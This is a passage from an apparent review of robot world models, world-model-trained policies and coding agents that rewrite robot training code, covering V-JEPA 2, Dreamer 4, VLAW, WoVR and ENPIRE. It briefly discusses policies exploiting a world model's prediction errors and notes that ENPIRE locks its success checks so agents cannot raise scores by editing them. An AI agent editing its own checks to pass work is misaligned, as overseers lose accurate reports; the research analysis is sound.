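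5. The robot carries out the resulting action, takes a new picture and starts again.

Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two labs that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a 2024 VLA trained on over a million robot recordings. Each lab ran ten trials per task, and the table shows the average of the two labs' results.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
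| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These results are impressive for so little robot data, but people did part of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination. Without them, a planner that looks only a short way ahead gains little by grasping the object first. People also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

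V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each action, while Cosmos, a world model that generates video, took four minutes. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, reports that V-JEPA 2 was about 15 times faster. But V-JEPA 2 also evaluated ten times as many possible actions, so it was about 150 times faster per action evaluated. Even so, a pick-and-place attempt with 18 actions needs almost five minutes of computing.

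Work in 2026 addressed several of these weaknesses. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, found that the encoder recorded the positions of things poorly because its training scored only the hidden patches. Scoring the visible patches too, along with other changes, improved grasping success on real arms by 20 per cent. *LeWorldModel* (2026) presented a JEPA with only 15 million parameters that plans up to 48 times faster than models built on large pretrained encoders. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) reported that JEPA world models capture velocity poorly, and that representing pose and motion separately fixes this and improves planning.

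The need for intermediate pictures is the hardest weakness to remove. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several predictors, each predicting further ahead and in less detail than the one below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal. The first predicted state on that route becomes the goal for the next level down, and the lowest level chooses the movements. In a simulated maze, this raised a four-legged robot's success rate from 18 to 73 per cent while using less computation. A version whose levels shared one representation did only about half as well, so splitting the route into stages does not explain the whole gain. The group also tested the method on recordings of real robots, but did not run it on one.

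### Dreamer 4 practises inside a simulator

V-JEPA 2 has no policy and plans each movement as it acts. The Dreamer models do most of this work in advance by training a policy inside the world model. They grew out of PlaNet, a 2019 system that planned with a learned model. The version in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) was the first algorithm to find diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a hand-designed sequence of tasks. It refined its model while playing, and every agent found diamonds within 100 million steps of play.

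A robot can't safely fail that often. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore trained their next version, Dreamer 4, on 2,541 hours of recorded human games, without letting it play the actual game. The world model first learned to predict the video. The team then added a policy that imitated the players and a reward model that recognised completed tasks. Finally, the policy practised inside the world model.

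A step of this practice starts from a real recorded moment. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next frame, and the two continue in turn. The reward model gives each imagined moment a reward *r*, and a value model estimates the total future reward *v*. Working backwards from the end, the program then calculates a return for each moment:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ [ (1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁ ]

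Here *γ* is 0.997, which makes later rewards count slightly less, and *cₜ* is 1 unless the episode has ended. The weight *λ* sets how much the return depends on the imagined future rather than the value model's estimate. The advantage is *Rₜ − vₜ*. Suppose there is no reward yet, *vₜ* is 0.40, *Rₜ₊₁* is 0.60 and *λ* is 0.9. The return is then about 0.58 and the advantage about 0.18, so the imagined future went better than expected. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, regardless of the advantage's size. A penalty keeps the policy close to the human players' behavior.

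Dreamer 4 found a diamond in 0.7 per cent of 1,000 hour-long Minecraft games. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to find one. No earlier agent had found one by learning only from recordings. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for a vision-language-action model trained on the same recordings.

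The VLA only imitated the players, so that comparison mixes the benefit of the world model with the benefit of reinforcement learning. Comparing Dreamer 4's own policy before and after practice is more informative. Practice raised the policy's success rates and helped it reach each milestone faster, with the largest improvements at the hardest steps. The policy also beat the VLA before it practised, which suggests that learning to predict video had already helped the network learn to act.

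Hafner and colleagues tested the world model by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with five in the best earlier model. But the model's context covers only the last 9.6 seconds. The team also trained the model on robot recordings, and people could steer a simulated robot arm to pick up objects. However, the team did not train a robot policy inside the model, so Dreamer 4's evidence for practice inside a world model comes entirely from Minecraft.

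Later work has brought the approach closer to robots. *Dream to Remember* (2026) used the older DreamerV2 with a real robot, both to learn new tasks in imagination and to rehearse old ones so the robot would not forget them. The company Reactor released an open copy of Dreamer 4's training code in July, according to Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026). Hafner has left Google DeepMind and now runs Embo, which is building AI for general-purpose robots.

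### The dispute over physical AI

Yann LeCun, who co-wrote V-JEPA 2, is the best-known advocate of predictive world models. According to The Logic, he argues that machines can't match people unless they can reason, plan and understand their physical surroundings. The V-JEPA 2 paper adds the practical argument that a robot should learn mostly by watching, because video of the world is plentiful and recordings of robots are scarce. Two companies pursuing the idea, LeCun's AMI Labs and Fei-Fei Li's World Labs, have raised billions of dollars, Palazzolo and Hornstein report in *Startup Founded by Ex-Nvidia Researcher Among New World Models Endeavors*.

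The case for VLAs is based on what they can already do. The robot trained with RECAP could make a double espresso within 200 seconds, while V-JEPA 2 would choose about a dozen movements in that time. A VLA also takes instructions in words, and it doesn't depend on long chains of predictions, in which errors build up. The newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* argues that conventional simulators are still more common in robotics than learned ones because most learned models aren't yet good enough to be useful.

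V-JEPA 2's large lead over Octo is weak evidence that world models outperform VLAs, since Octo poorly represents the VLAs of 2026. Supporters of world models also disagree about whether to predict pixels. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving, says it remains unclear whether realistic video models capture physical laws well enough to help with planning. The Dreamer line has also begun to move away from predicting pixels. Zenke Lab's *New paper* presents Dreamer-CDP, which learns its world model without reconstructing images.

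Other designs combine prediction with a policy that acts directly. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) feeds V-JEPA 2's representations into an existing VLA. A *world-action model* goes further by learning to predict the future and choose actions together. *V-JEPA Policy* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds one on the frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder. A predictor forecasts how the scene will develop, and a second network turns the predictor's internal state into a short sequence of movements. The model needs only one forecast per decision and does not compare plans.

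This design let Zhang and colleagues test whether learning to predict helps a robot act. They first trained the predictor alone on robot videos with written instructions but no record of the actions, then trained the whole system as before. Success on two real tasks for a two-armed robot rose from 45 to 80 per cent. On a simulated benchmark with unfamiliar conditions, it rose from 79.3 to 91.5 per cent. Training longer on the original demonstrations instead raised it to only 81.6 per cent.

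That supports LeCun's claim that robots can learn a lot by watching, but not the claim that they need to search through plans before acting. Another world-action model, *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026), which is not part of the Dreamer series, averaged 78.8 per cent on four real-robot tasks. The best competing policy, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, averaged 65.0 per cent. For now, the evidence favours joint models over either pure approach, though few studies have compared them with the strongest VLAs under equal conditions.

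### A better judge but a worse teacher

Making a world model more accurate may not improve the policies trained with it. Luo and colleagues warn that a more accurate predictor can produce less useful training data. An experiment with touch-sensitive robot hands shows how a model can be better for one purpose and worse for another.

In *DexTouch-WM*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a world model to predict both video and the pressure on a hand. People wore gloves with the same sensor layout as the robot hand. Adding 100 hours of their recordings to five hours from the robot raised the model's score for predicting the robot's contacts from 0.55 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect.

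The group then adapted two versions of the model to four new tasks, such as placing shoes and stacking bowls. One version learned from 200 robot recordings, and the other from 100 robot recordings and 100 human ones. To test how well each version could evaluate policies, Qin and colleagues ran three policies on the real robot and inside each version, and people scored all the attempts. Scores from the mixed-data version matched those from the real robot more closely, with an average correlation of 0.84 compared with 0.65 for the robot-only version. Most of that advantage came from the shoe task, and a correlation based on three policies is fragile.

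Both models were also too optimistic. The mixed-data model overrated the policies in 10 of the 12 combinations of policy and task. On the shoe-placing task, for example, π0.5 scored 0.45 on the real robot and 0.90 in the model. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) studies this kind of fault in robot world models and calls it "failure insensitivity". A model that rarely predicts failure can still rank policies correctly, but it is a poor guide to whether any of them is ready to use.

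The group next used both models to generate training data. They trained each policy on either 200 real recordings or 100 real and 100 imagined ones. In the imagined recordings, the actions came from real attempts, and the model generated what the robot would have seen and felt. The table gives average scores on the real robot, where 1 means every task was fully completed.

| Policy | All real data | Half from the robot-data model | Half from the mixed-data model |
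|---|---|---|---|
| FTP-1 | 0.731 | 0.688 | 0.694 |
| π0.5 | 0.625 | 0.563 | 0.494 |
| X-VLA | 0.500 | 0.506 | 0.400 |

The mixed-data model was better for evaluating policies, but two of the three policies scored lower after training on its imagined data than on the other model's. X-VLA's lower result depends on a single score of zero at standing a bottle upright. Without that task, X-VLA would have scored higher with the mixed-data model. The result for π0.5 is more consistent, with lower scores on three of the four tasks. Each score comes from only ten attempts. The group also did not train any policy on the 100 real recordings alone, so the experiment can't show whether the imagined data helped.

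One possible explanation is that judging and teaching require different kinds of accuracy. A person scoring an imagined attempt needs to see whether the bottle ends up standing. A policy learns to connect each image with a movement, so an image that puts the fingers a centimetre too far left can teach it the wrong movement even if the attempt ends correctly. Rehearsal may require less accuracy. In *Dream to Remember*, a second world model often failed to imagine unfamiliar tasks through to success, but its rollouts still helped a policy retain what it already knew.

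Practice in a world model can also hide the model's mistakes. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* points out that a prediction error may produce no failure signal in the real world. If the model wrongly predicts that a loose grip will hold a mug, the mug never falls in simulation, and the policy learns to grip loosely.

### When a new model changes how the robot learns

Han and colleagues explain that how a robot uses its world model determines whether an update to the model changes what the robot does or how it learns. Suppose engineers correct the arm's mistaken predictions about when it has a firm hold on the mug. If the arm uses the model to plan, as in V-JEPA 2, it can choose a better grasp on the next attempt.

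If the arm instead runs a finished policy and uses the model only for practice, it will keep missing the mug until that policy trains again. Correcting the model changes the experience the policy learns from, which is part of the learning procedure. A single correction can also change both the learning procedure and the policy's current behaviour. Dreamer 4's policy takes the world model's internal state as input, so retraining that shared network could alter the policy's behaviour before it practises again.

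Neither kind of update is recursive on its own. Some systems refit their world models whenever new robot data arrives, but if the refitting rule stays the same, this is no more recursive than updating RECAP's value model. Researchers can still test whether a new world model trains learners better than the old one by training matched learners in each and comparing them on the real robot.

The DexTouch-WM experiment is close to this test, but it compares two versions of a model rather than an old model and a new one. An improver that chose the version that ranked policies better would have picked the mixed-data model, and π0.5 would have learned less than with the other version.

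## Training a policy and its world model together

A world model is most accurate in situations its training recordings cover. A policy that practises inside the model changes as it learns and soon tries movements the recordings don't contain. In February 2026, three groups published nearly the same response to this problem. The policy practises in the world model, the robot runs the improved policy for real, and engineers refit the model on the new recordings before the next round of practice.

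### How VLAW works

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, built this loop from two existing models. The policy is the VLA π0.5, and the world model is Ctrl-World, which generates video of what a robot's cameras would record. They first fine-tuned π0.5 on 25 human demonstrations for each category of task. Each round then has five steps:

1. A real robot arm attempts each category of task 50 times, and people label each attempt a success or a failure.
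2. The world model trains on all these attempts, including the failures, mixed with the large set of robot recordings it originally learned from.
3. The policy acts inside the refitted model, starting from real recorded scenes, and produces 500 imagined attempts per task.
4. A judge, here a vision-language model fine-tuned on the labelled attempts, estimates the probability that each imagined attempt succeeded. The system keeps those above 80 per cent.
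5. The policy trains on the real and imagined successes together.

Training on the failures from step 2 makes the world model much better at predicting failure. Guo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded interactions, 30 successes and 20 failures, in the world model and compared the predicted outcomes with the real ones. A version fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations predicted success for 11 of the 20 failures. Adding the policy's own attempts to the training data cut this to 1, though the model then missed 4 of the 30 successes instead of 2.

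The experiments covered two rounds and five task categories, with one policy for all five. The main baseline trained only on successful real attempts, with the same number of real attempts per round.

| Task | Before practice | Real successes only, two rounds | VLAW, one round | VLAW, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 62% | 88% | 80% | 92% |
| Opening a book | 56% | 82% | 80% | 86% |
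| Wiping marks off a whiteboard | 46% | 76% | 72% | 86% |
| Scooping snacks into a bowl | 44% | 74% | 72% | 92% |
| Drawing a circle | 22% | 56% | 68% | 78% |
| Average | 46.0% | 75.2% | 74.4% | 86.8% |

A second baseline, the reinforcement learning method DSRL, averaged only 50 per cent. DSRL leaves the weights of π0.5 unchanged and adjusts the random noise from which the policy generates its movements.

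One round of VLAW did about as well as two rounds of training on real successes, so the imagined attempts roughly halved the number of real ones needed. Each average in the table comes from 250 test attempts, so the final lead of 11.6 points is unlikely to be due to luck in testing.

The lead was largest in drawing, the task the policy was worst at first. When the real robot fails to close a circle, the policy can retry many times from the same opening frame inside the world model, and some of those attempts may succeed. This helps with the shortage of hard examples that Mirchandani and colleagues found when a robot keeps only its real successes. Real successes still mattered, because drawing got worse when Guo and colleagues removed them from the policy's training.

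### What refreshing the model adds

VLAW's second round added more real successes to learn from, used a better policy to generate the imagined attempts, and refit the world model on newer recordings. The main baseline accounts only for the extra real successes. VLAW led it by 9.6 points after one round and by 11.6 after two, so imagined practice clearly helped, but there is little sign that the second refit made it more valuable. Measuring the refit's effect would require running the second round twice from the same policy and with the same real successes, once with the new world model and once with the old one.

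*World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this test. A robot arm had to place a cup on a plate and push a cube into a dustpan. The policy trained by reinforcement learning inside a world model that predicted both the video and whether the task had succeeded. A full practice run took 25 to 35 hours of computing, but nobody had to reset a scene.

After one round, success rose from 13.3 to 36.7 per cent with the cup and from 26.7 to 40.0 per cent with the cube. Liu and colleagues then added recordings of the improved policy to the training data, trained a new world model, and restarted practice from the original policy. Success then reached 50.0 per cent with the cup and 53.3 per cent with the cube.

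Because the second policy kept nothing from the first one's practice, its advantage should come from the new world model. This is the comparison that Luo and colleagues require for procedure improvement. But the evidence is weak. With 30 trials per result, the second round gained four successes on each task, for a total of 31 successes in 60 trials against 23 in 60, and chance could plausibly produce that difference. The new world model also had more recordings to learn from, and the same number of extra recordings of the original policy might have helped just as much.

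Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control in *WoVR*, though only in simulation. They used a conventional physics simulator in place of the real world and trained their world model on recordings from it. The policy started from one demonstration per task. The table gives average success on two sets of ten tasks.

| Recordings used to train the world model | Success after practice |
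|---|---|
| None (the policy before practice) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 of the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 of the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 of the original policy, then 1,000 of the improved one | 82.5% |

A thousand more recordings of the original policy added 1.7 points, while a thousand recordings of the improved policy added 6.7. This 5-point difference is the best evidence that refreshing a world model helps for reasons beyond the amount of data. It isn't conclusive, because the comparison doesn't include the spread over repeated runs, and the refreshed version also practised in two stages, so extra practice may have contributed.

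On real robot arms, WoVR raised the average success rate across three tasks from 51.1 to 80.0 per cent on one type of arm and from 15.5 to 28.9 per cent on a less precise one. An earlier method, WMPO, which trains the policy in a world model without this refresh, reached 64.5 and 18.9 per cent. WMPO also uses a different video generator, so these results don't isolate the effect of refreshing.

In all three systems, people wrote the rule for refitting the world model and the rule did not change, so even a decisive result would not satisfy R1.

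### How a policy exploits its model's errors

Suppose the robot arm can hold a mug firmly or loosely, and a firm grip works 80 per cent of the time, both on the robot and in the world model. A loose grip works only 30 per cent of the time on the robot, but the model, trained on few recordings of loose grips, predicts 90 per cent. Reinforcement learning inside the model makes the policy use the loose grip more often because that grip earns more reward there.

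| Share of loose grips | Success in the world model | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 75% |
| 50% | 85% | 55% |
| 100% | 90% | 30% |

Before practice, the policy's success rate is only 6 points too high in the model, so an engineer who checks the model then will probably find it good enough. The model's large error is in a movement that the policy rarely makes. Training then steers the policy towards that movement, while the success rate in the model rises steadily.

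Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *PlayWorld* that practice inside their world model raised a real robot arm's success rates by up to 65 per cent, but that prolonged training could keep producing apparent gains in the model while success on the robot fell. They give no figures for the fall, so its size and how soon it begins are unclear. They attribute it to small errors in predicted depth or contact, which shift the boundary between success and failure. In their account, a policy that keeps returning to the same few high-scoring imagined states adapts to those errors instead of getting better at the task.

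WoVR's training curves show an early stage of the same problem. Success in the world model kept rising while success in the physics simulator lagged behind, and the gap narrowed after the refresh. The problem also appeared in World-VLA-Loop's cube task, where the first-round policy learned to move in front of the cube because the first world model simulated such movements badly. After recordings of the improved policy were added to the training data, the next policy pushed more precisely.

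Exploiting a world model's errors doesn't always ruin a policy. In several runs by Yin and colleagues, policies learned movements that earned high rewards only because the model's predictions were false, yet these policies often still worked well on the robot. The group suggests that the robot never encountered the states involved, so what the policies had learned about them did little harm. When a policy's success rate rises in the model, the policy may therefore have become better or worse in reality, and engineers need real attempts to find out.

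Language models can suffer from a related problem called model collapse. When each generation trains on text written by the previous one, errors can accumulate and rare material can disappear. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work on how fast this happens and on collapse in code models that review their own code. The robot loops avoid the most direct form of model collapse because their world models train only on recorded attempts, never on their own generated video. In VLAW, the policy does learn from imagined attempts, but only alongside real successes.

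### Short rollouts, caution and fresh data

Keeping imagined rollouts short limits the damage, because prediction errors have less time to build up. If a serious error has a 2 per cent chance of occurring in each second, about a third of 20-second rollouts will contain one, compared with a tenth of 5-second rollouts.

Jiang and colleagues therefore began some of WoVR's imagined rollouts from recorded moments just before the original policy tended to fail. Average success in the simulated comparison was 82.5 per cent with these starts and 79.7 per cent without them. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to longer tasks by dividing each task into stages, each with its own starting states and rewards. Success at a four-stage phone-packing task on a real robot rose from 30 to 75 per cent, but that gain also includes the effects of a new multi-camera world model and smoother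 exploration.

Short rollouts cannot correct the model's error at the decisive moment. If the model wrongly predicts that a loose grip will hold, a one-second rollout is long enough for the policy to exploit that error. The method also needs someone to decide where rollouts should start. In WoVR, people set one starting time for each task.

Another approach is to select imagined successes more cautiously. When Guo and colleagues asked their judge for a yes or no, it passed 8 of 18 failed attempts in a hand-labelled sample. Requiring a probability above 80 per cent let far fewer through, but they measured only the threshold's effect on the judge, not its effect on the policy trained on the attempts that passed. A stricter judge also can't correct errors in the video itself. If the world model shows a loosely held mug staying in the gripper when it would really slip, even a perfect judge will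 pass the attempt.

Engineers could instead discount doubtful predictions, but they would first need to identify them. Yin and colleagues considered sending the robot to collect data wherever the world model was most uncertain. They found this hard to do reliably, partly because each update to the model shifts the uncertainty estimates.

They recommend the simpler precaution of keeping the policy close to its original version. In the mug example, a rule that capped loose grips at 20 per cent would keep real success at 70 per cent. But it would also slow the policy's improvement if the loose grip really were better.

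The evidence most strongly supports collecting fresh physical data, because it corrects the errors in the world model that the policy has started to exploit. If a loose grip works only in the model, the robot tries it, the mug falls, and the recording is added to the next model's training data. Near misses are especially useful. When Liu and colleagues left them out, the world model's video showed the right outcome for 54 per cent of real-robot test clips, down from 90 per cent.

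Yin and colleagues tried to prevent many such errors by collecting varied data before practice began. One model suggested tasks and a VLA attempted them, for up to eight hours without supervision. With 30 hours of this data, the world model's predicted success rates for 18 policies correlated with the real ones at 0.88. Yin and colleagues still advise using real attempts to decide when to stop training. World models can reduce the number of real attempts a robot needs, but none of these methods eliminates them.

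### Predicting where a policy will fail

A predictive model can also help a policy learn without generating any practice. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, trained a small network to predict only how likely a policy is to fail in a given situation, and used its risk score to decide where to collect training data. The policy learned from actual outcomes or expert demonstrations, so a wrong prediction during training would mostly waste effort rather than reward a bad movement.

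The method addresses a shortage of failures. If a policy fails once in 50 attempts, 1,000 random attempts produce only about 20 failures to learn from. A round of training works as follows:

1. The current policy runs under varied conditions, such as rough ground, sudden pushes or moved objects.
2. The criticality model trains on the outcomes and gives each candidate condition a risk score.
3. The system collects more data under high-risk conditions, while leaving every condition some chance of selection.
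4. A specialist policy trains on this data, with weights that correct for the uneven collection.

The weight for a condition *s* is

w(s) = P(s) / q(s)

where *P(s)* is how often the condition normally occurs and *q(s)* how often the system collected it. Suppose icy patches make up 1 per cent of the ground but 20 per cent of the collected data. Their weight is 0.05, so ice again makes up about 1 per cent of what the specialist trains on. The benefit is that this 1 per cent now comes from 20 times as many different icy moments.

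Concentrating training on rare cases can weaken performance on ordinary ones. On a simple classification problem, He and colleagues compared two training sets of equal size. The set with more kinds of rare case raised accuracy on unfamiliar rare cases from 45.4 to 77.2 per cent, but lowered it on ordinary cases from 92.4 to 70.8 per cent. They therefore keep the original policy and use the risk score to choose between it and the specialist. A wrong score can do more harm in this role, because it may put the weaker policy in control.

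Tests of the method covered a simulated quadruped, three sets of simulated arm tasks and a real arm. The combined systems reduced failure rates by 59 to 67 per cent for locomotion and manipulation, and by 8 to 25 per cent on benchmarks for vision-language-action models. These are relative reductions, so a 60 per cent cut would take a failure rate from 10 per cent to 4 per cent.

Part of the gain could come from having two policies to choose between. To check this, He and colleagues trained a specialist on randomly collected data and combined it with the original policy in the same way. In the three settings that used expert demonstrations, including the real arm, the version with guided collection failed less often than the one with random collection. Both versions had the same starting policies, amounts of data and training settings, so choosing data by risk probably helped. The quadruped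 comparison is weaker evidence because the versions had different budgets and settings.

"Recursive" in the title means that the loop repeats. Each round's policy produces new outcomes, which are used to retrain the criticality model that guides the next round. The quadruped went through six rounds and one set of arm tasks went through 17, while the other three settings had a single update each. He and colleagues state that their update rule stays fixed, unlike in systems that can modify their own learning procedure.

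Their method fits the loosest usage of "recursive self-improvement", in which any loop that feeds its results back into training may count. It is bounded self-refinement in Chen and colleagues' survey and fixed-process learning in Han and colleagues' terms, the same category as RECAP. The policy improved over repeated rounds, but those rounds do not test whether the method became better at choosing data.

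To find out, researchers could give an early and a late version of the criticality model the same starting policy and data-collection budget, then compare the resulting policies. They would have to choose the starting policy carefully, because a model trained on a skilled policy's rare failures may be poor at predicting an unskilled policy's mistakes.

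## ENPIRE and coding agents that run robot experiments

People wrote the training rules for RECAP, VLAW and the robot fleets, and nothing the robots did changed those rules. Coding agents can do part of the work of writing them. In ENPIRE, a system that researchers at NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley published in June 2026, agents rewrite a robot's training code, run the robot to test each version, and decide what to try next. Earlier programs rewrote reward functions this way, but only in simulation.

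### Rewards written by a language model

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots. Each round of the search has four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes 16 reward functions.
2. A fixed reinforcement learning routine trains a policy with each one.
3. A fitness function written by people scores the policies.
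4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, with a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

The record helps GPT-4 find reward terms that have little or no effect. For example, if a penalty for spinning too fast stayed near zero throughout training, GPT-4 can rescale it. After five rounds, Eureka's rewards beat rewards written by human experts on 83 per cent of its 29 tasks.

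Eureka depends on a fast simulator because one search trains up to 80 policies. On a real robot, 300 two-minute rollouts for each of those policies would take 800 hours, and learning a skill from scratch usually takes far more rollouts than that.

A reward that works in simulation can fail on a robot, because a policy may score well by overworking the motors or by relying on friction that the real floor doesn't have. To prevent this, *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tells the language model to include safety terms in the reward, such as a penalty for high torque. It also uses domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physical settings during training so that the policy learns to handle a range of conditions. To set the ranges, DrEureka first changes one setting at a time to find where a policy still works, and the language model then chooses narrower ranges within those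 limits.

The group tested the results on a real quadruped that was supposed to walk at 2 metres per second.

| Reward function | Who chose the randomization | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka's | No randomization | 0.00 m/s |
| DrEureka's | No randomization | 1.21 m/s |
| DrEureka's | Language model (average of 16 versions) | 1.66 m/s |
| Written by people | People | 1.32 m/s |

Most of the improvement over Eureka came from the safer reward, and randomization added the rest. The best of the 16 versions reached 1.83 metres per second, but the group could identify it only by testing all of them on the robot, so the average is the fairer comparison with the human design.

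Neither program is recursive, because GPT-4 and the search routine stay the same and each new task starts from scratch. DrEureka also uses the real robot only for a final test, so the robot's failures don't lead to better rewards. Ma and colleagues tried two older methods that adjust the randomization after real trials. These took 10 and 20 hours, compared with 3 for DrEureka, and produced slower robots.

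### How ENPIRE works

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) moves the cycle of revising and testing onto real hardware. It uses eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, cameras, a computer and its own coding agent. An agent can't experiment unattended unless the station can reset the scene and evaluate each attempt, so the work has two stages.

In the first stage, people help the agents build three services for each task:

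- **Safety limits** restrict where and how the arms may move. Crossing a limit ends the attempt as a failure and triggers a reset.
- **A success check** decides whether each attempt worked. A person records a few minutes of successes and failures, and the agent writes a program that tells them apart. For fastening a zip tie, the program checks from two camera angles whether the strap passes through the head.
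- **A reset routine** returns the scene to its starting state. For difficult tasks it sets the robot up just before the hardest step, for example holding a pin above its hole.

The researchers then lock these services, so that an agent cannot raise its score by editing the success check.

The second stage runs without people. Each agent receives the training code, internet access and the goal of succeeding 50 times in a row. It can write a control program directly, change how a neural network trains, or combine the two. The grippers limit their own force, so a badly aimed insertion stalls instead of breaking something.

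These options change different parts of the system. On Push-T, where the robot slides a T-shaped block onto a target, the agents wrote control programs, which changed the learner. Other agents that repair a robot's task programs also change the learner. On pin insertion, ENPIRE's agents changed the training code, which is part of the learning procedure.

### Following one idea

In one pin-insertion run, the agents tried 86 ideas in a little over three hours. The most successful idea highlighted on NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* project page is number 37, which limited how far reinforcement learning could move the policy away from demonstrated actions. Early in training, the network that estimates each action's value has been trained on few attempts and may overrate a strange movement. Penalizing departures from the demonstrations makes the policy less likely to follow such mistakes.

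An idea like this goes through five steps:

1. An agent reads the results so far, published methods and the other agents' work, then proposes a change.
2. It edits its own copy of the training code and trains a policy.
3. The robot runs the policy, while the locked services reset the scene and score each attempt.
4. The agent compares the success rate with earlier results and studies the videos and sensor logs.
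5. If the change helped, the agent keeps it and shares the code, which other agents can copy. Otherwise it drops the idea.

Idea 37 raised the team's average best success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Later adjusting the penalty's strength added 0.4 points, and halving the batch size (the number of examples in each training step) added 0.9.

The smaller gains could easily be luck. In a test of 50 attempts, each attempt is worth two points, and keeping the best of many scores tends to select lucky ones. One chart on the project page shows a 12.5-point rise labelled only "re-evaluate". If that means the agents retested an existing recipe, the rise was due to chance and was larger than the gain from their best idea.

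Idea 37's new recipe may also not account for all of its gain. The agents' instructions let them reuse trained networks and data from earlier ideas, so a later recipe could start with a better policy. Han and colleagues would require a test with matched learners before crediting the improvement to the code.

### Success rates and differences between agents

NVIDIA reports a 99 per cent success rate across Push-T, inserting pins, seating a graphics card in a motherboard, and tying and cutting zip ties. It counts an attempt as a success if the robot finishes within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded only 44 per cent of the time on each would also reach 99 per cent. In ENPIRE each retry follows the previous failure, so the result also reflects a useful ability to recover, but it is weak evidence of how often the first try works.

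The ENPIRE paper compared three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6. All three solved Push-T in simulation. Codex and Claude Code took about two hours to reach 95 per cent, and Kimi Code took about twice as long. Two of the three failed on the real robot. Friction and the block's movement vary between real trials, which makes it harder for an agent to tell whether an edit helped.

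The software around the model also affected its speed. On an easier version of real Push-T, Opus 4.7 worked more slowly in Codex than in Claude Code. More access to images didn't always help. Codex with GPT-5.5 first succeeded after about 55 minutes when it could look at images directly and after 72 minutes without images. It took 99 minutes when it had to ask a separate model to describe them, probably because the repeated requests slowed it down.

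### More robots do not make a better improver

Xiao and colleagues also varied the number of stations, with one agent per station. The last column below shows the number of robots multiplied by the time each search took.

| Task | Time with one robot | Time with eight robots | Robot-hours, one robot and eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | 5 and 16 |
| Pin insertion | Over 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes | Over 1.5 and about 5 |

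The larger fleet finished sooner but used about three times as much robot time. Each robot spent a smaller share of the search moving, because its agent spent more time reading what the others had done. Token use (the amount of text the language models process) grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, then rose sharply at eight. The newsletter Import AI (2026) notes that teams sometimes reached a higher final score than a single agent, probably because they explored more solutions.

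None of this shows that the agents became better at improving robots. Suppose one idea in 20 works and each takes 15 minutes to test. A single agent needs five hours on average to find one that works. Eight agents working in parallel need about 45 minutes because they test more ideas per hour, but each idea still has the same one-in-20 chance of working. Luo and colleagues therefore treat any improvement in the agents themselves as a separate question.

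Sharing code could matter if what one agent learns helps another choose better ideas. Researchers could measure this by comparing eight agents that share their work with eight that cannot, giving both teams the same robot time. Changing the size of the fleet doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because it also changes the number of trials.

### Carrying lessons to a new task

Another ENPIRE experiment comes closer to R1, the test of whether lessons from past repairs help an improver with new failures. After the pin-insertion search, the agents wrote a summary of how their training recipes had developed. The researchers removed the old recordings, logs and trained networks, then gave only the summary to agents starting on graphics card insertion. Those agents achieved a high success rate.

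The experiment can't show whether the summary helped because it lacks a frozen-knowledge control, in which the same agents would attempt the new task with the same robots and time but no summary. If a search on the new task took about as long as the single-robot pin search, five runs with the summary and five without would take about 15 robot-hours, which the eight stations could complete in an afternoon.

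If agents given the summary did clearly better, they might have learned how to search for better recipes, or they might have copied a useful one, such as idea 37's penalty. Researchers could test which explanation is right by giving both groups the best pin-insertion code and only one group the account of why each change had helped.

The faster redesign of the cube-stacking reward in *HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap. After each round of tuning, the system's main agent writes short notes on lessons such as which reward terms worked and which settings made training unstable. Later agents retrieve the notes that match their simulator, task or algorithm.

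In another HARBOR experiment, agents without "experience" succeeded at writing a reward in only 2 of 10 runs, compared with 9 of 10 for the full system. This doesn't show how much the agents' own notes contributed because, as Luo and colleagues point out, the version without "experience" also lacked the templates, reference material and rules of thumb that came with the system.

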